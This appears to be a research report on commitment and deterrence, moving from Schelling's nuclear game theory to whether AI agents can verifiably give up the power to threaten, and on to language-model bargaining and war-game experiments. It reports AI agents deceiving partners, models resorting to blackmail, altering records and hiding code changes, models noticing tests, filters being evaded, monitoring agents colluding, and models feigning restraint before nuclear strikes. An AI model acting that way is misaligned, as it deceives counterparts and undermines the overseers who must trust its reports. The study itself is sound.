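People sometimes respond to a power before its holder uses it. The robber looks for a rich man who could bind himself to pay, and the man's sincere intention never to make such a promise will not protect him. This cannot happen in the models with a single leader, because the follower reacts only to the commitment the leader makes.

Landis and Schwartzbach also imagine an enemy who threatens to punish a commitment. A new British prime minister writes secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy can read the letters and has irrevocably ordered its own submarines to attack if the letters order retaliation. Ordering retaliation would then bring on the attack it was meant to deter, but forbidding it would leave Britain exposed to attack.

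An enemy may also attack because a country cannot make a promise. Schelling pointed out that the threat of massive destruction deters an enemy only when it comes with an implied promise to spare him if he complies. A country too well equipped for a surprise attack may be unable to make that promise convincingly, so its enemy may strike first to avoid being disarmed.

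## Does being unable to strike back prevent attack or invite it?

A country may attack because it fears its rival will attack first, or because it expects to gain from attacking, even if its rival would have kept the peace. If the rival visibly cannot strike, the country has less to fear, but also less to lose by attacking. So whether the rival is safer depends on the country's motive.

### Attacking out of fear

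Schelling began his chapter on surprise attack with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would rather the burglar left quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same. Business partners who could each run off with the firm's money have the same problem.

Suppose peace is worth 50 to each of two countries, and being struck is worth −50. Striking first is worth 30, whatever the other side was planning. If a country thinks its rival will strike with probability *q*, waiting is worth 50(1 − *q*) − 50*q* = 50 − 100*q* on average. This is less than the 30 from striking first only if *q* is above 20%. A country that thinks the probability is 10% expects 40 from waiting, so it waits. If it thinks the probability is 30%, it expects 20 from waiting, so it strikes.

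If the rival visibly cannot strike, *q* is zero and the country has no reason to attack. Disarming in secret would not help.

Schelling found that such fears do not reinforce each other until two countries that both prefer peace go to war, provided both sides calculate coolly. Suppose each country is known to have a 15% chance of attacking by accident or through madness. Neither then has reason to strike, each knows this about the other, and the danger stays at 15%. If one country's chance is 25%, its rival will strike. The first country foresees this and tries to strike sooner, so war is certain.

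Fear builds up gradually only if people respond to danger by becoming more likely to shoot, as a nervous householder might. A warning system can make even a calm government more likely to shoot. If the system is sensitive enough to catch every bomber, it will sometimes report a seagull as one. When the danger seems to grow, a government accepts weaker evidence of an attack, which makes a false alarm more likely. Its rival then has more to fear and does the same.

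In Schelling's model, two equally trustworthy sides would do best to agree to have no warning systems, provided that both prefer peace to a successful surprise attack. An agreement only to make the systems less sensitive would be hard to check, because compliance depends on how long each government would wait in an emergency.

A side can even gain from being unable to surprise the other. In one of Schelling's examples, peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. One side has a 60% chance of attacking irrationally, and the other has a 20% chance. The calmer side expects 0.2 from attacking and 0.12 from waiting, so it attacks. The erratic side foresees this and attacks too, and both get 0. If the calmer side could not surprise the other, it would expect 0 from attacking and 0.08 from waiting, so it would wait. The erratic side would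 then have no reason to choose war. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the firm's vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

### Attacking for gain

Now suppose that striking first is worth 60. Since peace is worth only 50, the country attacks even if it is certain that its rival will not. The rival's inability to strike no longer protects it, but being able to strike back would. If retaliation reduces the value of a first strike by 40, to 20, the country prefers peace.

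| Value of striking first, before any retaliation | Rival cannot strike at all | Rival can only strike back |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Peace | Peace |
| 60 | Attack | Peace |

Retaliation does not have to be certain to deter an attack, which matters because a threat to retaliate may be hard to believe. A 30% chance of losing 40 is an average loss of 12, which reduces the value of striking from 60 to 48, and any chance above 25% is enough to deter the attacker.

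The safest rival in this example can strike back but gains nothing by striking first. Many weapons are useful both for striking first and for striking back, but Schelling thought some came close to serving only one purpose. A missile that can destroy cities but not the enemy's missiles would punish an attack but not prevent retaliation. If it is on a submarine the enemy cannot find, its owner also has no need to fire it early. Schelling suggested that Americans should perhaps want the Soviet Union to have such submarines too, since a government confident that its forces would survive has less reason to strike first.

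Disarmament can make war more likely if it removes the power to retaliate. Schelling imagined a country that needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack so it can retaliate, where each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs slightly more than 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. Larger arsenals on both sides make a disarming attack harder, but they also make any war that does occur more destructive.

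### When toughness provokes and when it deters

The examples so far treat the rival's behaviour as given, but in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) let both sides choose. Two countries share a disputed territory, and each can either leave things as they are or send troops to claim more. If both send troops, they fight. If only one does, the other can give way or fight at a disadvantage. Each country knows how much political and diplomatic harm it would suffer by sending troops, but not how much the other would suffer.

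The following figures fit their model. The whole territory is worth 100 to each country, and half is worth 71, because the first half matters more than the second. If both move, each has an even chance of winning everything. A country that lets the other move first would have only a 5% chance of winning a fight, so it gives up the whole territory instead.

Suppose each side loses 10 in a fight. If its rival moves, a country gets 50 − 10 = 40 by moving too and nothing by holding back. If the rival holds back, the country gets 100 by moving and 71 by holding back, so it gains only 29 by moving. It therefore has more reason to move when it expects its rival to move. If sending troops reduces its payoff by 35, it will leave alone a rival that visibly cannot move, because the gain of 29 is less than 35.

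Now suppose a fight costs 30. Moving against a rival that also moves brings only 20, but moving against one that holds back still brings 29. If sending troops costs a country 25, it will move only if it thinks the rival probably won't. If the country can see that its rival is unable to move, it now has reason to take the territory.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that toughness provokes toughness when fighting would do fairly little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, toughness deters. They think it mostly deterred during the Cold War, when looking weak was dangerous because each side would back down from a disastrous war if the other moved first. Where fear is the main problem, they recommend diplomacy that builds confidence. A missile shield can likewise frighten a rival into acting or discourage it from acting, depending on the situation.

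These results assume that a country that holds back can always avoid war by giving way. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that if a surprise attack led automatically to war, a large advantage from striking first could make fear the main danger, even when war would be very damaging. So their model does not remove Schelling's worry about nuclear surprise attacks.

Governments can also misjudge whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Before the First World War, leaders in Germany and Britain believed that attackers did, but the trench warfare that followed favoured defenders.

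### Giving up the means of attack

A country that might attack for gain can sometimes benefit from making itself unable to attack. *Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) studies games in which players can first rule out some of their own actions and then choose among the rest. *Commitment games revisited* (Ishii, 2022) illustrates the idea with the payoffs below. The labels "cooperate" and "attack" are this report's, and Row's payoff comes first.

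| | Column cooperates | Column attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row attacks** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row does better by attacking, whatever Column does. Column would rather cooperate with a peaceful Row, but it expects an attack, so it attacks too and each gets 1. If Row visibly gives up the means of attack, Column gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by attacking, so it cooperates and both get 2. Row gains because Column attacked only out of fear.

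If Column could get 3 by attacking a peaceful Row, disarming would leave Row with 0. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, note that ruling out harmful actions can bring others to cooperate in some games, but that no such one-sided step brings mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. The two sides need conditional commitments, in which each agrees to cooperate only if the other does.

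Players who are both tempted to attack can sometimes take turns giving up options. In a larger game of Ishii's, each player gets 1 without commitments. If they rule out actions in a single round, without leaving the choice to chance, they can get at most 2 each. With four rounds they can get 9 and 10, because each time one player gives up a tempting action, the other can safely give up another.

Giving up options over several rounds does not always achieve more than giving them up at once. In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006) found no advantage to extra rounds when two players each choose a point on a scale, such as a tax rate. They also found that, even after giving up options, the players usually miss the best outcomes available to them.

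### Why strong states fail to coerce weak ones

Great powers often fail to get what they demand from small countries, though they would usually succeed if weakness invited pressure and made resistance hopeless. Serbia in 1999 and Iraq in 1990 and 2002 defied American demands and then faced American attacks. In a review cited by the political scientist Matthew Cebul, Robert Art and Patrick Cronin examined 15 prominent American attempts at coercion and found no complete successes and more failures than partial successes.

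Todd Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, discusses the Soviet demands on Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted islands, a naval base at Hankö and a new border to protect Leningrad, because he thought Finland might be unable or unwilling to stop a German invasion. Finland was too weak to threaten the Soviet Union by itself, but this did not reassure Stalin, who made the demands partly because Finland was also weak against Germany.

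Finland refused, and the Soviet Union attacked on 30 November. After more than three months of fighting, Finland gave up more territory than Stalin had first asked for, but perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers had died. Stalin had expected an easy victory. Sechser thinks Stalin might have changed his demands if he had foreseen these losses, so Finland's ability to resist would have protected the country better if he had recognised it beforehand.

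Sechser argues that strong states fail at coercion partly because they demand more. Suppose a coercer and a target dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, but fighting would do damage worth 30 to the coercer, 10 to a tough target and 20 to a soft one. A tough target expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so it will accept a demand of up to 60, while a soft one will accept up to 70. The coercer doesn't know which type it faces. Demanding 70 instead of 60 gains it 10 if the target is soft, but a tough target would fight, leaving the coercer with 50 − 30 = 20 on average. The higher demand therefore gives the coercer more on average only if the chance that the target is tough is below 20%.

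Now suppose the coercer is stronger and wins 60% of the time. A war does 10 worth of damage to the coercer, 15 to a tough target and 30 to a soft one. The safe demand is 75 and the risky one is 90. The coercer expects 50 from a war, so it will make the risky demand if the chance of a tough target is below 37.5%. If 30% of targets are tough, the weaker coercer demands 60 and always gets it, while the stronger one demands 90 and is refused 30% of the time, but still averages 78.

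A high failure rate therefore does not show that weakness protects the target. Every target keeps 40 against the weaker coercer. Against the stronger one, a soft target keeps 10, while a tough one keeps 25 on average after a war.

Sechser thinks a record of 210 threats from 1918 to 2001 fits his argument. But he reports that threats succeed less often when the target has the military advantage, which does not support his argument.

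A target also has to consider what the coercer will demand next. If a target that yields easily gives way, the coercer learns this and can demand more. The target may therefore fight over a demand it would accept if it knew no others would follow. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser argues that a coercer could offset this risk by demanding less or offering something in return, but that military strength makes it harder to judge how much less to demand or how much to offer.

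A threatener can therefore gain from being unable to make further demands later. *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (2018) reports that, in a set of more than 200 threats, coercers with limited ability to make future challenges succeeded more often. Their limits seem to have reassured targets in the way a promise to stop would. Strong states find it harder to make that promise credibly, according to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, because the power that makes their threats believable also makes targets doubt they will hold back afterwards. Its evidence is a survey of Americans about an imaginary dispute with China, which is only indirect evidence of how governments behave.

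### Do nuclear weapons help a state make demands?

Political scientists disagree about whether even nuclear weapons help states coerce others. In a 2013 study of more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001, Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that demands from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states. They argued that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing what a state wants, and that using one would have severe consequences for the state that used it.

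In the same year Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion from 52 observations of nuclear-armed opponents in crises, finding that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. He counted each confrontation from both sides, so he had far fewer than 52 independent cases.

The two studies partly answer different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked at demands to change the status quo and compared nuclear states with all others. Kroenig looked only at crises between nuclear states, where a side could succeed by keeping what it already had. Nuclear weapons may help a state resist pressure without helping it take anything. If nuclear states also make larger demands, as Sechser's model suggests, their demands could fail as often as other states' even if the weapons helped.

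### Did Schelling misread Cuba and Vietnam?

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow objects to Schelling's whole approach in *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006). He argues that people understand signals only through their history, culture and past dealings with each other, which Schelling's reasoning leaves out. He also thinks Schelling took his assumptions from microeconomics and a narrow American view of the Cold War, and so misrepresented the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam.

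In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles after an American blockade and threats of force. But President Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, so the outcome was not simply a win for the firmer side. Zagare (2014) supports Lebow on this case, finding that Schelling's explanation conflicts with the view most scholars now hold.

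Vietnam is the more damaging case. In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, Daniel Ellsberg (1970) wrote that Washington put growing pressure on North Vietnam from 1964 to make it stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Some officials, he wrote, may have hoped to repeat their success over Cuba. The pressure failed. Lebow recalls that the political scientist Janice Gross Stein predicted in 1965, after hearing Schelling lecture, that bombing would not humble Hanoi.

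Schelling's own part in planning the bombing is uncertain. History News Network's *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War* calls it crucial, while the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005) argues that critics have exaggerated it and misread his work.

One reply to Lebow is that Schelling's reasoning also allows for the failure in Vietnam. Hanoi valued control of the South more than what the bombing destroyed, so it had no reason to comply. But this explanation is easier to give after a war than before one. Schelling himself warned in 1960 that a theory of rational conflict might prove to be a caricature of real behaviour.

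Another reply is to build better models. Zagare criticizes several game-theoretic accounts of the Cuban missile crisis and proposes a more general one. In *The Cuban missile crisis as a dynamic chicken game*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath try to include the details of the crisis and estimate the risk of nuclear war.

Better models still require the knowledge that Lebow says Schelling neglected. A government can calculate what its rival will do if a first strike is worth 30 or 60 to that rival, but it cannot learn from the calculation which figure is right. In 1939 Finland's leaders had to judge how much Stalin feared Germany, and how much of their country he would have wanted even without that fear.

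## Can an AI agent be made unable to threaten in a way its rivals can check?

Giving up the means of attack reassures a rival only if the rival can see that those means are gone. Inspectors can count missiles, but an AI agent is software, which its owner can copy, edit or replace within minutes.

An agent is *unable to threaten* if, whatever another party does, it cannot commit to harming that party. In the earlier example, companies A and B are negotiating a joint venture. B might send an AI agent and want A to see that it cannot threaten a price war, perhaps so that A does not rush to make threats of its own. B could take away the agent's harmful tools, its authority, its means of sending a threat or its inclination to make one.

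### Removing the power

An agent with no access to B's price lists cannot start a price war unless it breaks into systems that B never gave it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes how a rival could check this. The agent works inside a sealed program called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through tools listed in a contract that both parties sign. It must supply a mathematical proof that each action complies with the contract, and the Airlock blocks any action whose proof fails. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking, whatever the agent's reason for choosing that hotel, because the contract requires a rating of at least 7 out of 10 and the hotel has none. A contract for B's agent could list only tools for making, accepting and rejecting offers.

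B could instead let the agent commit the company only to the terms of the venture, which the agent must be able to do to sign the deal. A can read the agent's mandate, much as Schelling's seller knew the limit on the buyer's agent. If the agent then threatens a price war, A knows that B has no obligation to start one. But B's directors can widen the mandate at any meeting, and the mandate does not physically stop an agent that can change prices from cutting them.

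Another option is to let the two agents exchange only prices and quantities, so that B's agent cannot put a threat into words. A can check this restriction without inspecting B's systems, because its own agent uses the same form. B's agent can still use a number as a threat if both sides know a code, and B can explain the code in an email.

A trained disposition against threatening is the hardest of these to rely on. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading language models play six games in groups. In each round, every agent made a private plan, announced a move to the others and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, the agents had privately planned more than 90% of their departures from what they announced. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break its word almost every time in another, so good behaviour in one kind of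 negotiation is weak evidence of good behaviour in another kind.

Training does change behaviour. According to a follow-up on the research blog of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, leading models had resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios, but there has been substantial progress since then on the same tests. In other simulated workplaces, though, the researchers still found agents altering records and hiding code changes.

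### What the principal can still do

None of these measures stops B itself from making threats. B can give the agent new instructions or replace it with one that has more tools. B's chief executive can also call A and threaten the price war directly. The agent's incapacity protects A only if B needs that agent to carry out the harm, or if B can't make threats either.

Schelling argued that an incapacity must be visible, irreversible and known in time. The Airlock meets these conditions while a contract runs, because both parties check it before they sign and neither can change the terms alone. But the travel contract expires after 30 days, and such a contract would not stop B from threatening to start a price war on day 31.

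B could also promise not to threaten A by any route, and put down a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks the promise. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies such promises, including "disarmament", a commitment not to take certain actions. Others can check afterwards whether the promises were kept by watching what the players do, and courts or a concern for reputation can enforce them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that proving what goals an agent has is harder, because it seems to require a detailed view of how the agent makes decisions.

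Checking afterwards works better for threats than for surprise attacks. A country can hide a missile until it fires, but a threat is useless unless the victim hears it, so A will always know that B has broken its promise. A may be unable to prove it, though, since B can make the threat by telephone and demand A's silence. In the earlier example, B's share rose by 15, from 50 to 65, when only B could threaten. If A could prove the threat half the time, the deposit would have to exceed 30 to outweigh that gain.

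### Proving which program is running

A can trust an inspection of B's software only if it knows that B is running the program A inspected. *Remote attestation* is a way to prove this. The program runs in an isolated part of a computer, where the hardware calculates a fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the code. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that B cannot reach, and A compares it with a fingerprint A has calculated from the approved program. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a system that lets machines with chips from different makers check each other this way, so neither company would have to use the other's hardware.

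Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used attestation to prove that an agent's replies had passed through a particular safety filter. The check detected all 210 of their attempts to tamper with the filter, the certificate or the reply. Replies took about a third longer, and the rented computer cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a basic one.

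The certificate proves only that the filter ran, not that the agent is safe. One of the filters tested caught only 54% of unsafe messages, so many threats might still get through a filter that B has attested. Because A has to be able to read the filter's code, B can read it too and practise getting round it. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes certifying conduct as well, by checking whether an agent's observed actions stay within its authorised job.

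A can also use attestation to check which language model B is using. But this doesn't tell A what the model will do, because nobody can work that out by inspecting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

### Reading the other agent's code

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program in full. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching to a different one, because the other player's program would then defect.

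This program is fragile, since changing a single character of one copy makes both attack. Later researchers designed a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate if they can search through proofs that are long enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, put this theory into a form that a computer can check. They also studied programs that get only partial information about each other, as companies with secret models would. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more information led to more cooperation.

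Proofs have been little help against programs written by strangers. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. Attempts to analyse that code failed so badly that the top three finishers ignored it and played at random.

Language models are better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers had scrambled all the names in the code. Newer models would presumably do better. Agents told to write deceptive programs tried to, but gained little over their opponents. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*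 (2025) also uses language models as approximate readers of other agents' strategies.

Glass's players were short documents in plain English rather than code. A language model read both players' documents and decided whether one player would share 60 units with the other or keep them all. Strategies that shared with cooperative players and took from exploiters did best. Clear writing matters a lot in this game because a player misread as selfish loses about five times as much, in Glass's measure of benefit, as a player gives up by sharing.

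But Glass's documents were always accurate because the judge carried out whatever they stated, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's programs did exactly what their code specified. A language model's instructions are only one influence on what it does. B could show A peaceful instructions, and even attest that its agent had received them, and the agent might still not follow them.

### Testing a copy

A could instead run a copy of B's agent through many practice negotiations and see whether it ever makes a threat. If the agent threatens in 5% of negotiations, the chance that it gets through 100 tests without making a threat is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it threatens in only one negotiation in a thousand, that chance is about 90%, and A would need about 3,000 tests to reduce it to 5%.

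These figures are valid only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real negotiations. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models an evaluator who tests one copy of an AI system and then decides whether to deploy another. In a well-designed test, the system cannot tell that it is being tested. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) makes the same assumption when it shows that the chance of missing bad behaviour falls exponentially as the number of tests grows. The assumption often fails, since some models have remarked during blackmail tests that the situation looked staged.

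Testing may also reveal more than B wants A to know. If A can run the agent privately, A can find out the worst terms the agent would accept and then offer exactly those. B might therefore agree only to tests by a third party.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, said that mutual transparency had no practical applications yet and that nobody had studied the benefits of simulation with real strategic agents. The 2026 work on attestation and contracts has made an agent's software and tools easier to check, but not its inclinations. Ciliberto and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that their contracts hold under certain assumptions about the Airlock and its tools, but they leave the question of how well the system serves real users to later work.

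### How the same tools help threateners

If B can prove that its agent will never start a price war, it can use the same technology to prove that its agent will start one unless A pays. Hammond and colleagues therefore call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". An AI system that can prove it will erase private information is easier to trust than a person, who cannot forget at will. But a ransomware gang gains leverage over its victims if it can prove that it will restore their files after payment.

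The ability to commit also gives people a reason to remove themselves from decisions, since a threat is less believable if somebody can call it off. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called "Dead Hand" to ensure a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. A person who can intervene may also fail to. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

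In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Jesse Clifton (2020) explains why transparency can either hinder or encourage commitments. A country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before it is finished. But a driver has less reason to throw out his steering wheel if the other driver cannot see him do it. Clifton also observes that better ways of making commitments, such as enforceable contracts, seem to have brought large gains from trade.

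Courts already treat promises and threats differently. Clifton notes that they enforce contracts but typically do not let someone who makes a threat ask to be locked up for failing to carry it out. The companies that run Airlocks could adopt a similar rule, and Ciliberto and colleagues suggest requiring extra approval or disclosure for some contracts. Such a rule would be hard to write, because a penalty for breaking a promise is also a commitment to do harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of an online course, points out that social norms depend on the ability to punish. Agents that could never harm anyone could not enforce them.

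Transparency also has a drawback for the agents' own principals. Duclaux and colleagues study cooperation partly because AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work may collude instead, and agents that know more about each other can collude more easily.

### Racing to commit first

If several agents can bind themselves, each may rush to do so first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes agents that care only about the consequences of their choices. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat. Whoever commits first therefore wins, so agents have a reason to commit before they have thought carefully. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide early to punish anyone who bullies them. Their ideas of a fair demand differ slightly, and when they meet years later, they go to war. People can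 seldom bind themselves so firmly, but an AI system might be able to do it just by changing its code.

Clifton illustrates the danger with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If neither commits to driving straight on, both get 0. If only one commits, that driver gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both commit, they crash and get −10 each. When they choose simultaneously, a driver gains by committing if the other is less than 10% likely to commit. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each commits 10% of the time, so they crash 1% of the time.

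| Who can commit | A's average | B's average | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1% |
| Only B | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A alone visibly gives up the ability to commit, the danger of a crash disappears, but A does worse because B commits every time. If both give it up, both do better than in the race. But once A has given it up, B would gain by secretly keeping the ability, so each needs a way to check the other.

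In the joint venture, A could protect itself by refusing B's demands, without threatening anyone. This does not work in Chicken, because refusing to give way is the same act as carrying out the threat. A designer who lets an agent commit to refusing there restores its power to threaten.

Agents could also take turns giving up options, like the players in Ishii's larger game. Deng and Conitzer proved in *Disarmament Games* (2017) that two players can reach every desirable pair of payoffs this way if they can rule out particular ways of randomising between actions. If they can rule out only whole actions, as when a company removes an agent's tools one by one, working out whether a given result is possible can take an impractical amount of computation.

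The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) disputes Kokotajlo's view that agents would be under pressure to commit quickly (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). That pressure depends partly on the rules. If commitments took effect only after a waiting period, an agent that committed first would gain less, because its rival could still respond. But somebody would have to enforce the waiting period, and an agent that found a way to bind itself sooner would have the advantage again.

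## How do AI agents that hold back fare against agents that press or threaten?

In the joint venture example, company A gets 35 instead of 50 if only company B can threaten. Researchers could test this prediction by letting two AI agents bargain after removing one agent's power to threaten and telling the other agent so. The experiments described here instead compare agents that hold back with agents that press harder, and the agents that held back could nearly always have pressed harder too. An agent that prefers not to threaten may change its mind, and its rival may take that into account. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about agents that cannot threaten.

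### Nuclear crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital, with sanctions and invasion in between. Each side also announced its intended action, truthfully or not. On later turns, its rival could compare the announcement with what it had done.

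The scoring favoured aggression. The side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was wider. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. A model that answered an invasion with a diplomatic protest therefore usually lost territory, whatever its reasons. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but Payne ranked the models by wins, so a win after a nuclear exchange counted as much as a win without one.

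Some games could run for 40 turns, while others had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

### How rivals read GPT-5.2's restraint

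Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely did anything drastic, and when it didn't do what it had announced, it usually did something milder. Its rivals noticed, and in one game Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 had twice bluffed about deploying nuclear weapons and that its credibility was shattered. In another game, Claude had already used a small nuclear weapon while GPT-5.2 had only announced that it was considering using its own. Claude decided this was the moment to break GPT-5.2's resolve, and went on to win.

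GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude was probably watching for hesitation and would take restraint for weakness, but it still held back. It had 57% of the two sides' combined nuclear power in these games, yet it lost because its rivals did not expect it to use its nuclear forces.

GPT-5.2 often made threats, so this is weak evidence against agents that cannot threaten. Payne counted 241 statements in which it said what it would do if its opponent took some step, compared with 34 from Claude. But it rarely responded when the opponent took the step, so it behaved more like an agent that cannot strike back than one that cannot threaten. The scoring rewarded attacks for their own sake, so its rivals were attacking for gain, and a country that cannot strike back is badly placed against such rivals.

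Restraint was harmless when both sides showed it. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and finished almost level, with neither going further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In each of the other 20 games, at least one side used a nuclear weapon or went further. Two copies of Claude reached that point on the fourth turn, and their game was over by the seventh. Anyone who cared about the damage as well as the result would much prefer the game between the GPT-5.2 copies.

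### What deadlines changed

GPT-5.2 became one of the most dangerous players when games had a deadline, using nuclear weapons in every one of them. Its most extreme action in a typical game with a deadline was threatening to destroy the enemy's cities, compared with moving nuclear weapons forward in a typical game without one.

GPT-5.2's earlier restraint made its later escalation more effective. In a 12-turn game, Claude led by nearly 4 points on turn 11 and was close to outright victory. GPT-5.2 had failed to follow through on a nuclear threat, which Claude took as a sign that its opponent's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. In a game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear demonstration or threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional attack. On turn 19 it launched several nuclear strikes while Gemini was expecting conventional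 war.

In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was behind on the last turn and would lose everything unless it acted, with no later turn in which to recover. Payne suggests that OpenAI had trained the model to avoid escalation by rewarding answers that human raters liked, and that this training made it reluctant to escalate but still able to. It showed some reluctance even when it did escalate. GPT-5.2 twice launched an all-out nuclear war, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action that the simulation's random accidents escalated. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

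The evidence about deadlines comes from 12 games between GPT-5.2 and other models. GPT-5.2 won six, all of them among the eight games with a deadline. If its wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, this would happen about 3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But in some of the scenarios with deadlines, players were also told that defeat would mean the destruction of their country or government. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

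This is the most worrying result in the study for anyone who wants to build a harmless agent. GPT-5.2's restraint was visible enough to invite attack, but a rival that relied on it could be surprised near the end, when the stakes were highest. If GPT-5.2 had lacked nuclear weapons and its rivals had known it, they would not have had to fear that surprise, but GPT-5.2 would also have lost the option that won it several games.

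### Did the threats work?

When a model used a nuclear weapon or took an even more extreme step, its opponent de-escalated on the next turn in only 4 of 28 cases. Another count in Payne's paper puts the rate at 18% for the same kind of step, and 25% for a wider group of 268 actions that includes nuclear warnings and deployments. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, so "de-escalation" always meant choosing a less aggressive action.

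Spoken threats did about as well. Of 285 statements of the form "if you do this, I will do that", 77 (27%) were followed by a de-escalation on the next turn. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude were nearly the same, at 27% and 29%, although Payne argues that opponents learned from GPT-5.2's record of inaction to discount what it said, and their written assessments support him. These rates don't show that the threats had any effect, because opponents might have de-escalated just as often without them.

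At least once, threatening seems to have backfired. In one scenario, both players were told that the enemy was preparing a first strike. GPT-5.2 announced a final nuclear warning on three turns in a row and used more force each time. Gemini concluded that the warnings were cover for a coming attack, and on the fourth turn it launched an all-out strike. Gemini would not have had that reason to strike if its rival had been visibly unable to launch such an attack, although it might have found another.

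None of these was a threat in Schelling's full sense, because the game gave the models no way to bind themselves. A model could promise retaliation on one turn and decide against it on the next. Schelling would have expected the low success rate, because nobody was obliged to carry out the threats. An agent that made no threats would probably have lost little in this game, provided it still defended itself when attacked.

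### Pressing for a better deal

Most bargaining involves no threat of war, and an agent can press its opponent just by asking for more. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a board game based on *Risk*. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of conquering two particular regions. The first to succeed wins. Players can talk privately in pairs, agree not to attack each other and lend each other troops, but their agreements are not binding.

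O'Neill and colleagues used six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI as the players. They then changed one player's instructions or abilities and replayed the game from 162 starting positions.

| Change to one player | Games won |
|---|---|
| No change | 22.2% |
| Told to propose deals that favour itself | 30.9% |
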